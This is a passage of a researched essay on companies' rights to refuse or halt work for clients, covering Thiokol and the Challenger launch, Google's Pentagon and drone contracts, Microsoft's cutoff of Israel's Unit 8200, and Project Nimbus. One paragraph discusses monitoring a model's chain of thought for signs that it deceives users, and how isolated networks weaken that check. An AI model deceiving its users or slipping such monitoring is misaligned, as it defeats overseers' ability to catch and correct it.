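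Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues in Utah, and they took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, but both gave up when they saw they were not persuading anyone. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, made the final decision without polling the engineers.

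The managers had a technical argument. In earlier tests, an O-ring had sealed even after engineers cut large pieces out of it, which suggested that it could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen. But Mulloy's testimony indicates that these tests took place at ordinary temperatures, so they were weak evidence about a seal stiffened by cold. The managers also expected the backup ring to hold if the primary failed, but Boisjoly doubted that it would.

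Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. He said he realised only days later that the roles had switched: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that the seals would all fail, because five of the six joints held the next day.

At about 11 pm Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald later said he had refused to sign it, and Kilminster signed instead. In Florida, McDonald kept arguing. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry, and they said it was not his concern.

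Mulloy and his superior telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, at about 11.30 pm to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich and three other senior launch officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. The House Committee on Science and Technology, however, found no evidence that telling Aldrich and his superior would have changed the outcome. After the accident had killed seven people, the launch director said he would have waited until the temperature reached 53°F.

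### Thiokol's right to refuse

Thiokol's managers could have prevented the launch, without breaking the company's contract, by repeating their initial refusal. The ordinary duty to proceed may require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, but here NASA was asking for the supplier's approval. NASA's readiness process started with written certificates from the contractors, and Hardy had just said that he would respect a refusal.

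This right, however, rested more on custom than on a rule at the moment of launch. The House Committee on Science and Technology found no firm requirement for contractors to agree to a launch just before lift-off, and recommended that NASA make each principal contractor give a clear statement of readiness.

Another contractor's warning that morning showed why objections need to be clear. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, was worried that ice on the launch tower could damage the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles, though the ice did not cause the accident. Rocco Petrone, the head of Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. One of them told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this as a reservation about a small risk and went ahead. The commission agreed with him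 that Rockwell's position was ambiguous, but it also criticised NASA for seeming to want proof that the launch was unsafe.

Thiokol's first answer had been much clearer than Rockwell's, but only the company had the right to give it. Codes of ethics tell engineers to put public safety first, yet Boisjoly himself accepted that managers may hear an engineer's advice and then decide. He had no right of his own to tell NASA that Thiokol's engineers still objected, although he could have spoken up when the call resumed.

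### What Thiokol stood to gain and lose

Thiokol's contract rewarded low costs. According to *Space Shuttle Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), a study by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, NASA paid the company's costs plus a fee. Thiokol also kept 60% of any saving against the target cost, up to a limit. In January 1986 it expected to save about $18 million, which would have earned it $10.8 million. The penalty for losing a shuttle or its crew was $10 million, which NASA could collect only if it showed that the joint did not meet the contract's specifications.

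These terms gave Thiokol little reason to launch on 28 January rather than a few days later. If anything, they favoured waiting, because the company also earned a bonus when its motors flew successfully. They do more to help explain why nobody fixed the joint in the years before. The House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that NASA's contract incentives mainly emphasised cost and schedule and did too little for safety and quality.

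The next contract was a better reason to please NASA. According to a GAO official's testimony, *NASA's Shuttle Booster Rocket Motor Procurement* (Socolar, 1986), NASA and the contractor were negotiating an order for 120 to 180 motors at the time of the accident. The existing order, worth about $627 million, covered 46 motors and some materials for later ones. At the same price per motor, the new order would have been worth roughly $1.6 billion to $2.5 billion.

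NASA had also announced on 21 January, six days before the teleconference, that it intended to find a second supplier, and four rivals were interested. But the plan did not threaten Thiokol's next order, because the second supplier would start deliveries only as Thiokol finished that order. Thiokol would still get at least half of the one after it. The second supplier would also have to pay for its own qualification tests, which the four firms expected to cost between $52 million and $101 million.

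NASA therefore could not have replaced Thiokol quickly if the company had refused to approve one launch. Socolar argued that depending on a single supplier weakened the government's bargaining position and gave the supplier less incentive to correct safety problems. He reported that Thiokol had dropped three of seven mandatory government inspections of the O-rings without permission, though NASA thought it unlikely that a defect in the rings had caused the accident. Thiokol had more bargaining power that night than its managers used, but they may still have worried about offending the officials the company was negotiating with.

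### Commercial pressure or accepted risk

The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". The timing supports this, since the engineers' evidence had not changed during the half-hour break, but the managers now knew that their customer disliked the recommendation. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him, saying that managers were more used to such comments than engineers. None of the witnesses quoted in the commission's account of the decision recalled anyone mentioning the new order that evening.

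The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the idea that managers had knowingly risked lives for money. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*), she argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to treat damage to the seals as normal. Each time the seals behaved worse than expected, engineers studied the damage, found a reason to think the safety margin was still adequate, and approved the next flight. Every safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", and stressed that the people involved were mostly following their organisations' rules.

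Mulloy similarly told Congress that NASA had recognised a design flaw, kept flying without fixing it, and "convinced [itself] that it was an acceptable risk". The Rogers Commission also traced the accident to this history, so its view was broader than the remark about a major customer suggests.

Vaughan's account explains why 24 successful flights carried more weight on the call than Boisjoly's photographs. The engineers and managers she describes shared a culture in which a technical argument needed numbers, and Boisjoly could not quantify what he had observed. But the gradual acceptance of seal damage does not by itself explain why Thiokol's managers reversed their position. The engineers had accepted damaged seals within the range of temperatures they knew, and they refused to go outside it. The managers agreed with them until NASA objected. Most plausibly, years of accepted damage made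 the launch seem defensible, and the wish to satisfy an important customer made the managers readier to defend it, whether or not anyone mentioned a contract.

GAO noted that Thiokol might have cited the negotiations over the next order to argue in court that NASA had obtained the launch recommendation through "economic duress." NASA and Thiokol settled, so no court ruled on the argument.

### The company's bill and the engineers' careers

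Under the settlement, Thiokol gave up $10 million of its fee. In return, NASA agreed not to reach a formal conclusion about the company's responsibility, although NASA officials told GAO they considered Thiokol culpable. NASA had considered making Thiokol replace the lost hardware, possibly including the orbiter, at its own expense. Instead, NASA paid the company's costs of about $505 million for the redesign and recovery work, but no fee. At the 6.2% fee rate NASA paid on other work soon after the accident, Thiokol gave up roughly another $31 million in profit.

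The restructured contract was larger because the motors needed so much extra work. Even after the $10 million reduction, the most Thiokol could earn in fees rose from $84.4 million to $86 million, and the company expected later changes to bring it to $109.2 million. NASA changed the incentives by basing part of the fee on its own assessment of Thiokol's work, including quality and reliability. GAO (1989) reported that NASA planned an open competition to supply a more advanced motor. Congress cancelled that motor in 1993, and Thiokol and its successors made the shuttle's booster motors until the programme ended in 2011.

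The engineers who told the commission about the teleconference fared worse at first. According to GlobalSpec, Boisjoly said Thiokol's managers and lawyers had advised them to answer only yes or no. He and McDonald gave full accounts anyway. Thiokol then moved McDonald to a lesser job and kept Boisjoly away from NASA, even though he was working on the redesign.

In May 1986, members of Congress responded to Thiokol's treatment of the whistle-blowers with a resolution to ban the company temporarily from NASA contracts (Congressional Record Index, *Morton Thiokol, Inc*, 1986). The resolution never became law, but it threatened the business that Thiokol's managers had been anxious to protect. The company restored McDonald's standing and put him in charge of redesigning the joint.

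Some colleagues at Thiokol shunned Boisjoly, his health suffered, and he went on leave that summer and never returned to his job. He sued the company, partly under the False Claims Act, but a federal court dismissed the case in 1988. That year the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for scientific freedom and responsibility, and he later lectured on engineering ethics. Thiokol's right to withhold approval had not protected Boisjoly or McDonald from their own employer, and McDonald got his position back only after Congress threatened the company's contracts.

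## Google and the Pentagon, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Google's employees got the company to give up its part in a Pentagon programme called Project Maven. They had several months to do it, whereas Thiokol's engineers had only one evening to persuade their managers and failed. In 2026, Google signed a much broader agreement with the Pentagon despite its employees' opposition.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The software picked out objects such as vehicles and people so analysts could focus on the relevant footage. Google worked on it as a subcontractor, supplying machine learning tools and technical help. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. But *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026)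 reports that the analysis also fed into the military's targeting work.

The contract was small by Google's standards. The Next Web puts it at a few million dollars. Press reports in 2018 put it at $9 million, a figure that Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, had mentioned to staff. But leaked emails suggested that executives expected the work to grow.

About 4,000 employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Google did not break the contract or stop work early, so the government had no claim for damages.

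The protest ended Google's involvement, but the military kept using the technology. Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Anthropic's Claude later reached classified networks through Palantir's version.

### The 2018 principles and their removal

Within a week of Greene's announcement, Google published a set of AI principles. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", it ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai said, however, that Google would continue to help armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

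The ban on weapons left much open to interpretation. Someone could argue that it allowed Maven because the project's principal purpose was to interpret video, or that it prohibited Maven because the results helped to select targets and so directly facilitated injury.

That October, Google decided not to bid for the Pentagon's main cloud computing contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), former research scientist Alex Turner's account of the later dispute, attributes the decision to Google's principles. At the time, Google said it could not be sure the work would comply with those principles, and that it also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The contract was worth far more than Maven had paid, but Google might not have won it.

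On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a more complex geopolitical landscape (quoted in Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work*, 2026). He also argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments on national security.

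The new principles still refer to human oversight, international law and human rights, but Google now weighs a project's benefits against its harms instead of ruling out particular uses in advance. Turner objects that this is not a principle, because a company can always persuade itself that the benefits are greater. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* notes that Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". The values behind the principles may have stayed the same, but Google had removed the two prohibitions.

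Google had adopted the principles on its own, so it could remove them without anyone else's consent. It no longer had a published ban on weapons work when it signed the 2026 agreement, so the agreement could not violate one.

According to Hassabis, DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on condition that nobody would use its technology for military or intelligence purposes. In 2018 DeepMind also pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who became Google's chief scientist, signed this pledge personally, so a change to Google's corporate principles did not release them from it.

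### The agreement for classified work

Under its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, Google supplied Gemini, its family of AI models, for use on unclassified systems. In late April 2026, Google and the Pentagon amended the agreement to cover classified networks, which the military uses for work including mission planning and weapons targeting.

Google has confirmed that the contract exists but not its details, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. The main account of the wording comes from the news site The Information. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that this report relied on a single anonymous source. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) relays the main terms:

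- the Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose";
- both sides accept that Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for weapons that pick their own targets, unless people have "appropriate" oversight and control;
- Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making";
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

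The evidence is strongest for the permission to use Gemini for any lawful purpose. A Pentagon official confirmed that the agreement contains such language, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Evidence for the other terms depends on The Information's report. The Intercept obtained papers from Google's 2025 agreement through its lawsuit, but in September it was still waiting for the government to produce the classified agreement.

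If the reported wording is right, the limits on surveillance and weapons are very weak. "Should not" expresses an expectation, whereas a binding prohibition would normally use "shall not". The limits also apply only to use without "appropriate" human oversight, and nothing in the reported terms gives Google the right to decide what is appropriate. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had analysed the Defense Production Act, told Nolan that Google's deal lacked even the guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance that OpenAI's seemed to contain. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other terms might undermine that guarantee.

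The requirement that uses be lawful does not rule out mass surveillance. Legal experts told Nolan that current law lets agencies buy commercial data about Americans from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to such surveillance.

The veto clause might matter little alone, because software suppliers do not usually approve their customers' operations. Combined with the weak limits, however, it would make it hard for Google to stop work because the government had misused Gemini. Google would first have to show that the government had broken a binding term. The clause covers only lawful decisions, but the government would be the first to judge what is lawful.

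The duty to adjust safety settings could have the most practical effect. Bullock reads it as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses. On that reading, Google would have agreed in advance to changes that the government might struggle to force on a developer under the Defense Production Act. The reported wording covers settings and filters, so it does not clearly oblige Google to retrain the model.

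### Google's defence and its critics

Google defended the agreement by citing uses such as logistics, translation, fleet maintenance and cybersecurity. It told the Washington Examiner that providing "API access to our commercial models" on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. Google also said it remained committed to the "consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

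Turner thinks the phrase "API access" is misleading because it suggests that requests go to Google, which could check them. He believes Google instead installs servers inside a secure military network with no connection back to the company. This is his inference, and Google's statement does refer to access "on Google infrastructure", but it would be surprising if the Pentagon let Google's ordinary staff read classified requests.

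Isolation would also weaken a safeguard against deception by the model. Google DeepMind's safety framework discusses monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it is deceiving its users. On an isolated network, the military would have to do this monitoring, and Turner doubts that it would have people trained to do so. He wants the military to develop the expertise with the government's AI testing centre, rather than have Google's engineers read military secrets.

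On Monday 27 April, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that this was the only way to ensure Google did not become associated with harmful uses, which might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". News of the signed agreement came out within about a day. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously that the letter later reached about a thousand signatures.

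The employees' demand went well beyond weapons and surveillance, and would also have stopped Google from helping with translation or aircraft maintenance on a classified network. Turner signed the letter but disagreed with where it set the limit. The signers had a good reason for setting it there, because Google cannot enforce restrictions on particular uses if it cannot find out what those uses are.

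Turner had spent part of his holiday writing a narrower alternative. His 25-page framework would have barred autonomous targeting without human control and the profiling of people without specific grounds, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division, would have advised on contracts, delaying them by ten days at most. Google's leaders could have overridden its advice, but any override would have been disclosed to the AI staff in a yearly report.

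On 1 April Turner sent the framework to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. He never received an assessment from the senior staff. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. He thinks Google could then have walked away, and that if it had shown independence earlier, it might have been able to form a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic.

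He resigned and left on 9 June. Collins (2026) reported that month, in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, that René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of Google's Android software, had also resigned over the agreement. In October the engineer Sofia Liguori left over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Biddle (2026) reports, in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that the April agreement had disturbed her so much that she stopped work the next day, using sick leave and holiday.

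Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who also resigned in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control the Pentagon's use of its AI and little ability to see it (BBC report, much of it reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). Google replied that it reviews all public sector contracts through a consistent process that includes checking them against its AI principles and acceptable use policies. Google could use that process to examine the terms before signing, but Kirsch was concerned about what happens afterwards.

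### The drone swarm contest

Two months earlier, however, an internal review had led Google to drop its bid in a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to develop software that would turn spoken commands into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. The Pentagon wanted a link between people and machines that would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of such systems, according to SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms*.

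Google's proposal advanced, but on 11 February 2026 the company told the government it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, based on records Bloomberg had reviewed. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reported that a spokesperson later said the company wanted to concentrate on projects where its models were most effective.

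The order of events suggests that the review influenced the decision, but it doesn't prove that ethics was the only reason. The April letter played no part, because Google had withdrawn more than ten weeks before the employees sent it.

An entrant in a contest like this has not yet promised to deliver anything, so it can normally withdraw without a cure notice, a claim for the cost of a replacement or a dispute over the duty to proceed. Google lost only its chance of a share of the prize money, and the Pentagon had other entrants to choose from, including OpenAI, xAI and Palantir. Withdrawing a model that armed forces already rely on for their daily work can interrupt operations, and the supplier may have to pay for the disruption.

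| Work | Google's commitment at the time | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | A contract with several months left to run | Let it expire |
| Pentagon cloud contract, 2018 | None | Decided not to bid |
| Drone swarm contest, 2026 | A proposal that had advanced | Withdrew |
| Classified work, 2026 | A signed agreement | Stayed |

Google has thus left or turned down military work several times without breaking a contract. The drone contest was easier to judge than the classified agreement because its purpose was clear from the start. An ethics review of the agreement had to consider every lawful use the Pentagon might make of a general-purpose model. Turner asks how Google can weigh the benefits against the harms of uses it will never hear about. A company that wants its ethics review to decide such questions would need to approve uses one at a time or put the exclusions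 in the contract.

### Why the staff had less leverage in 2026

In 2018, employees asked Google to give up a small contract that was due to end anyway, so Pichai could satisfy them by letting it expire. Most of the staff heard about the classified agreement only after Google had signed it, when giving in would have meant renegotiating with the Pentagon or trying to withdraw. Google never announced the deal internally, and Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat.

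Refusing had also become riskier, because the Pentagon had just declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for rejecting similar terms. In January it had given its AI contractors 180 days, until 8 July, to accept "any lawful use" of their products. Turner had warned managers that Google was likely to give in because it held many government contracts and was facing antitrust cases. Senior managers assured him that the leadership would never sign such a deal.

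Google's rivals made it easier for it to agree. OpenAI and xAI had already signed, and on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google could argue that refusing would not keep AI out of classified work, since Palantir's takeover of Maven had already shown that the Pentagon could easily find another supplier.

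The employees were in a weaker position too. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had reduced the staff's bargaining power, and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the 2018 protest. Liguori said her contract barred her from criticising the company for life. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by December the company was considering changing such clauses.

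Turner had expected a mass petition to fail. He thought a few people who were hard to replace would have more influence, and that Google could break up a larger group by offering some of its members retention bonuses. He concentrated on Dean, and about 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. In March, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. But Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to resign, because he would have expected such a threat to secure at least one binding limit in the contract. This is a guess, since Dean might have made the threat without securing any.

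Dean left Google in August, the same month Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman of DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). No public evidence links Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

The protests made the Pentagon hesitate, but not for long enough to stop the agreement. In March the New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the court brief had added to their concern. They feared that Google might agree to broad use and then leave again. Google had left Maven lawfully, at the end of a contract, but its exit still hurt its standing with the Pentagon eight years later.

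Steinhorn argues that DeepMind's London staff still have considerable leverage because their skills are scarce and the company worries about losing them. On 5 May, staff tried to use that leverage by asking Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite, and by demanding an end to the use of its AI by the US military and Israel (AFP, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026). Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026).

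The talks did not satisfy the unions. On 12 November they asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that decides such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Bot Mutiny estimates that about 1,000 employees would be eligible for membership, while Steinhorn puts the number at 1,200. At the start of December the staff were still preparing to vote.

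The organisers want employees to have a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including technology that could help a government kill civilians indiscriminately. DeepMind says that the unions could bargain only over matters such as pay, hours and holidays. British law covers only those three subjects when a union wins recognition without the employer's consent, though the two sides can agree to discuss others. Even if the unions won the ballot, they would need Google's agreement to negotiate over military work.

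## Microsoft, Project Nimbus and cutting off a military customer

Google's employees wanted their company to refuse military work or let it lapse. In September 2025 Microsoft went further and switched off some of the cloud and AI services that an Israeli intelligence unit was already using. Google and Amazon's cloud contract with Israel, Project Nimbus, reportedly forbids them from cutting off the government even if it breaches their terms of service.

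### The intercepted calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian had obtained.

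The leaked documents mostly concern the business relationship. Unit 8200's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in November 2021, and planned to move up to 70% of the unit's data to Azure. Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though the documents don't show how much of this belonged to the unit.

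Anonymous intelligence sources said the unit had used the recorded calls to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and to find grounds for arrests in the West Bank. Several also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting, and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found seven weeks later.

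### What Microsoft could see

In May 2025, Microsoft said that it had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms (Microsoft, 2025). After the August reports, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

The ministry was an ordinary commercial customer, so Microsoft's standard terms of service, acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct applied to it. Microsoft relied on its terms of service, which ban mass surveillance of civilians. Its public terms for online services also let it suspend a customer, to the extent reasonably necessary, for violating the acceptable use policy.

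The reviewers did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not read their content in this kind of investigation. Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. These contained evidence of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Such records can show that a customer is storing a lot of data, and where, but they are much weaker evidence of what the data is. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access. The May review had also relied on interviews and company documents, so the later review probably reached a different result because the allegation was more specific.

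Smith wrote that the evidence supported "elements of" the Guardian's reporting, but did not say that it proved a breach. Abraham (2025), a journalist who worked on the investigation, goes further, reporting that Microsoft's letter to the ministry said the army had violated the terms. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, adds that the company gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use had been consistent with the terms. In practice, Microsoft acted on partial evidence and left it to the customer to prove compliance. It might have struggled to prove a serious breach in court without reading the files.

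### What stopped and what continued

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions but kept working with Israel's defence ministry. According to the Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom (2025), Unit 8200 lost large-scale data processing and AI analysis tools, but Microsoft remained a key supplier to the army. It still provides the ministry with software, professional services, cloud storage and AI services such as translation, and it helps protect Israel's networks from attack. Dozens of army units were using its cloud before the decision.

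The unit had apparently moved the recordings by the time Microsoft acted. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, relays the Guardian's report that the unit transferred up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. The account relies on unnamed sources, and neither Amazon nor the army answered the Guardian's questions about it. If it is right, Microsoft's decision interrupted the analysis of the calls but did not reduce the amount of data the unit held.

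Employees had been protesting for more than a year. In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at Microsoft's annual conference. On 20 August police arrested 20 people, including current and former employees, at a protest on the company's campus near Seattle, and a week later several protesters occupied Smith's office. Microsoft dismissed four employees over the August protests, citing serious breaches of its policies, and had already fired others for disrupting company events. The protest group, No Azure for Apartheid, called the September decision an "insufficient" win and credited its own pressure for it. The timing suggests that the press investigation was the immediate cause of the decision, since the staff's earlier complaints had led only to the review that found nothing. But the protests, and a July request from 60 investors for better monitoring of customers, made it harder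 for Microsoft to ignore the new allegations.

Microsoft closed its inquiry in June 2026 with the same factual findings as in September (The National, 2026). It promised closer human rights checks before it signs national security contracts and said it would re-examine how its staff abroad handle security clearances. An employee who holds a clearance from a foreign government may be unable to tell Microsoft what a customer is doing. Staff can also now anonymously report concerns about how the company's technology is used.

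The inquiry left much unexplained. The Decoder, a German AI news site, points out that nobody had examined the military data and that the report does not mention departures at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Press reports in May had said Microsoft fired the subsidiary's general manager, and the digital rights group EFF complained that the public had to guess whether the investigation was the reason.

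It also did not end objections to the business Microsoft had kept. A Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200, according to ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026). On 7 December two campaign groups asked the Dutch privacy regulator to investigate Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, which they allege support an Israeli military app that Palestinians must use to request permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family (Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*). The same day, a coalition of legal groups sent the company a second warning that its remaining contracts were probably contributing to violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

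### The army headset

In 2019 Microsoft had refused to give up a military contract. It had won the $479 million deal in November 2018 to develop US Army headsets based on HoloLens, its device for overlaying digital images on what the wearer sees. The army wanted soldiers to use the headsets in combat and training, and one stated aim was to increase lethality. In February 2019 dozens of employees asked the company in an open letter to cancel the contract, saying they had not signed up to develop weapons.

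Nadella answered that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. The company had already said that employees with ethical objections could ask to move to other work. In 2021 the army agreed to spend up to about $22 billion on the headsets over ten years. Some soldiers who tested them had headaches and nausea, and in 2025 Microsoft handed the programme to the defence company Anduril.

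In 2019, the US Army intended to use the headsets as the contract provided, and staff asked Microsoft to abandon the contract because of that agreed purpose. In 2025, Microsoft had evidence that Unit 8200 was doing something Microsoft's terms prohibited. This difference explains the two decisions better than Nadella's principle does, because Israel also has an elected government. The 2025 decision also cost Microsoft less money, since it kept most of its Israeli military business.

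### The terms of Project Nimbus

Israel chose Google and Amazon in April 2021 to provide cloud services to its public sector and military under Project Nimbus. Press accounts usually describe Nimbus as a $1.2 billion contract. Reuters' *Israel picks Amazon's AWS, Google for flagship cloud project* (2021) used that figure for the initial investment in data centres inside Israel, and put the whole project at more than $1 billion. The contract runs for an initial seven years and can be extended.

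The evidence for Project Nimbus's terms varies in quality. The Israeli government has published a 63-page overview, which The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes. Communications Today reproduces remarks to reporters by Zviel Ganz, a Finance Ministry lawyer, describing some of the terms. The evidence for the most restrictive terms comes from leaked Finance Ministry documents obtained by the Guardian, including a final version of the contract. The Wire, an Indian news site, republished +972's account of them.

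| Term | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An "adjusted" set of terms replaces the suppliers' usual ones | Published overview |
| The government may use any service in the suppliers' catalogue | Published overview |
| The suppliers may not shut down services, or deny them to particular government bodies | Ganz's remarks to reporters |
| The suppliers may not restrict Israel's use even if it breaches their terms of service | Press account of leaked documents |
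| A supplier that does so faces legal action and heavy financial penalties | Press account of leaked documents |

The adjusted terms are confidential, so the exact wording of the ban and the size of the penalties are not public. But Ganz's remarks are good evidence that some ban of this kind exists. When asked whether the companies could decide to shut down their services, he replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no."

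According to a Finance Ministry analysis in the leaked documents, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This resembles the "any lawful use" clauses that the Pentagon has sought, with Israeli law as the standard. Officials wrote that they wanted to prevent the companies from dropping a customer they decided was "causing them damage". They had in mind pressure from employees and shareholders, as well as lawsuits in Europe.

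The contract also reportedly requires a supplier to alert Israel with a coded payment if a foreign court orders it to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The amount is based on the country's telephone code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). The officials acknowledged that their demands might conflict with US law and force a company to choose between breaking the contract and breaking the law.

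### How Google and Amazon responded

Google knew before it bid that it would have little control. In December 2020 one of its lawyers warned executives that the contract would be non-negotiable, that the government could change it unilaterally, and that Google would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages over breaches of the permitted uses. A confidential internal report also concluded that Google could not control what Israel did with the technology, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Google still signed the contract, and in July 2021 its cloud director for Israel, Boaz Maoz, said the company would fulfil it "in its entirety" even if some employees objected (Orbach, *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done*, 2021). Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins over Nimbus in April 2024, and more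 soon afterwards.

Google has repeatedly said publicly that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. The published overview contradicts this unless the adjusted terms contain the same limits, and Google declined to comment on those terms when The Intercept asked. After the 2025 leak, Google would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, but it said any suggestion that it evaded US law was false. Amazon said that it had no process for getting around its confidentiality obligations and no "visibility into" its customers' work. The Finance Ministry denied that it compelled companies to break the law. It confirmed that Google and Amazon were "bound by stringent contractual obligations" but did not disclose them.

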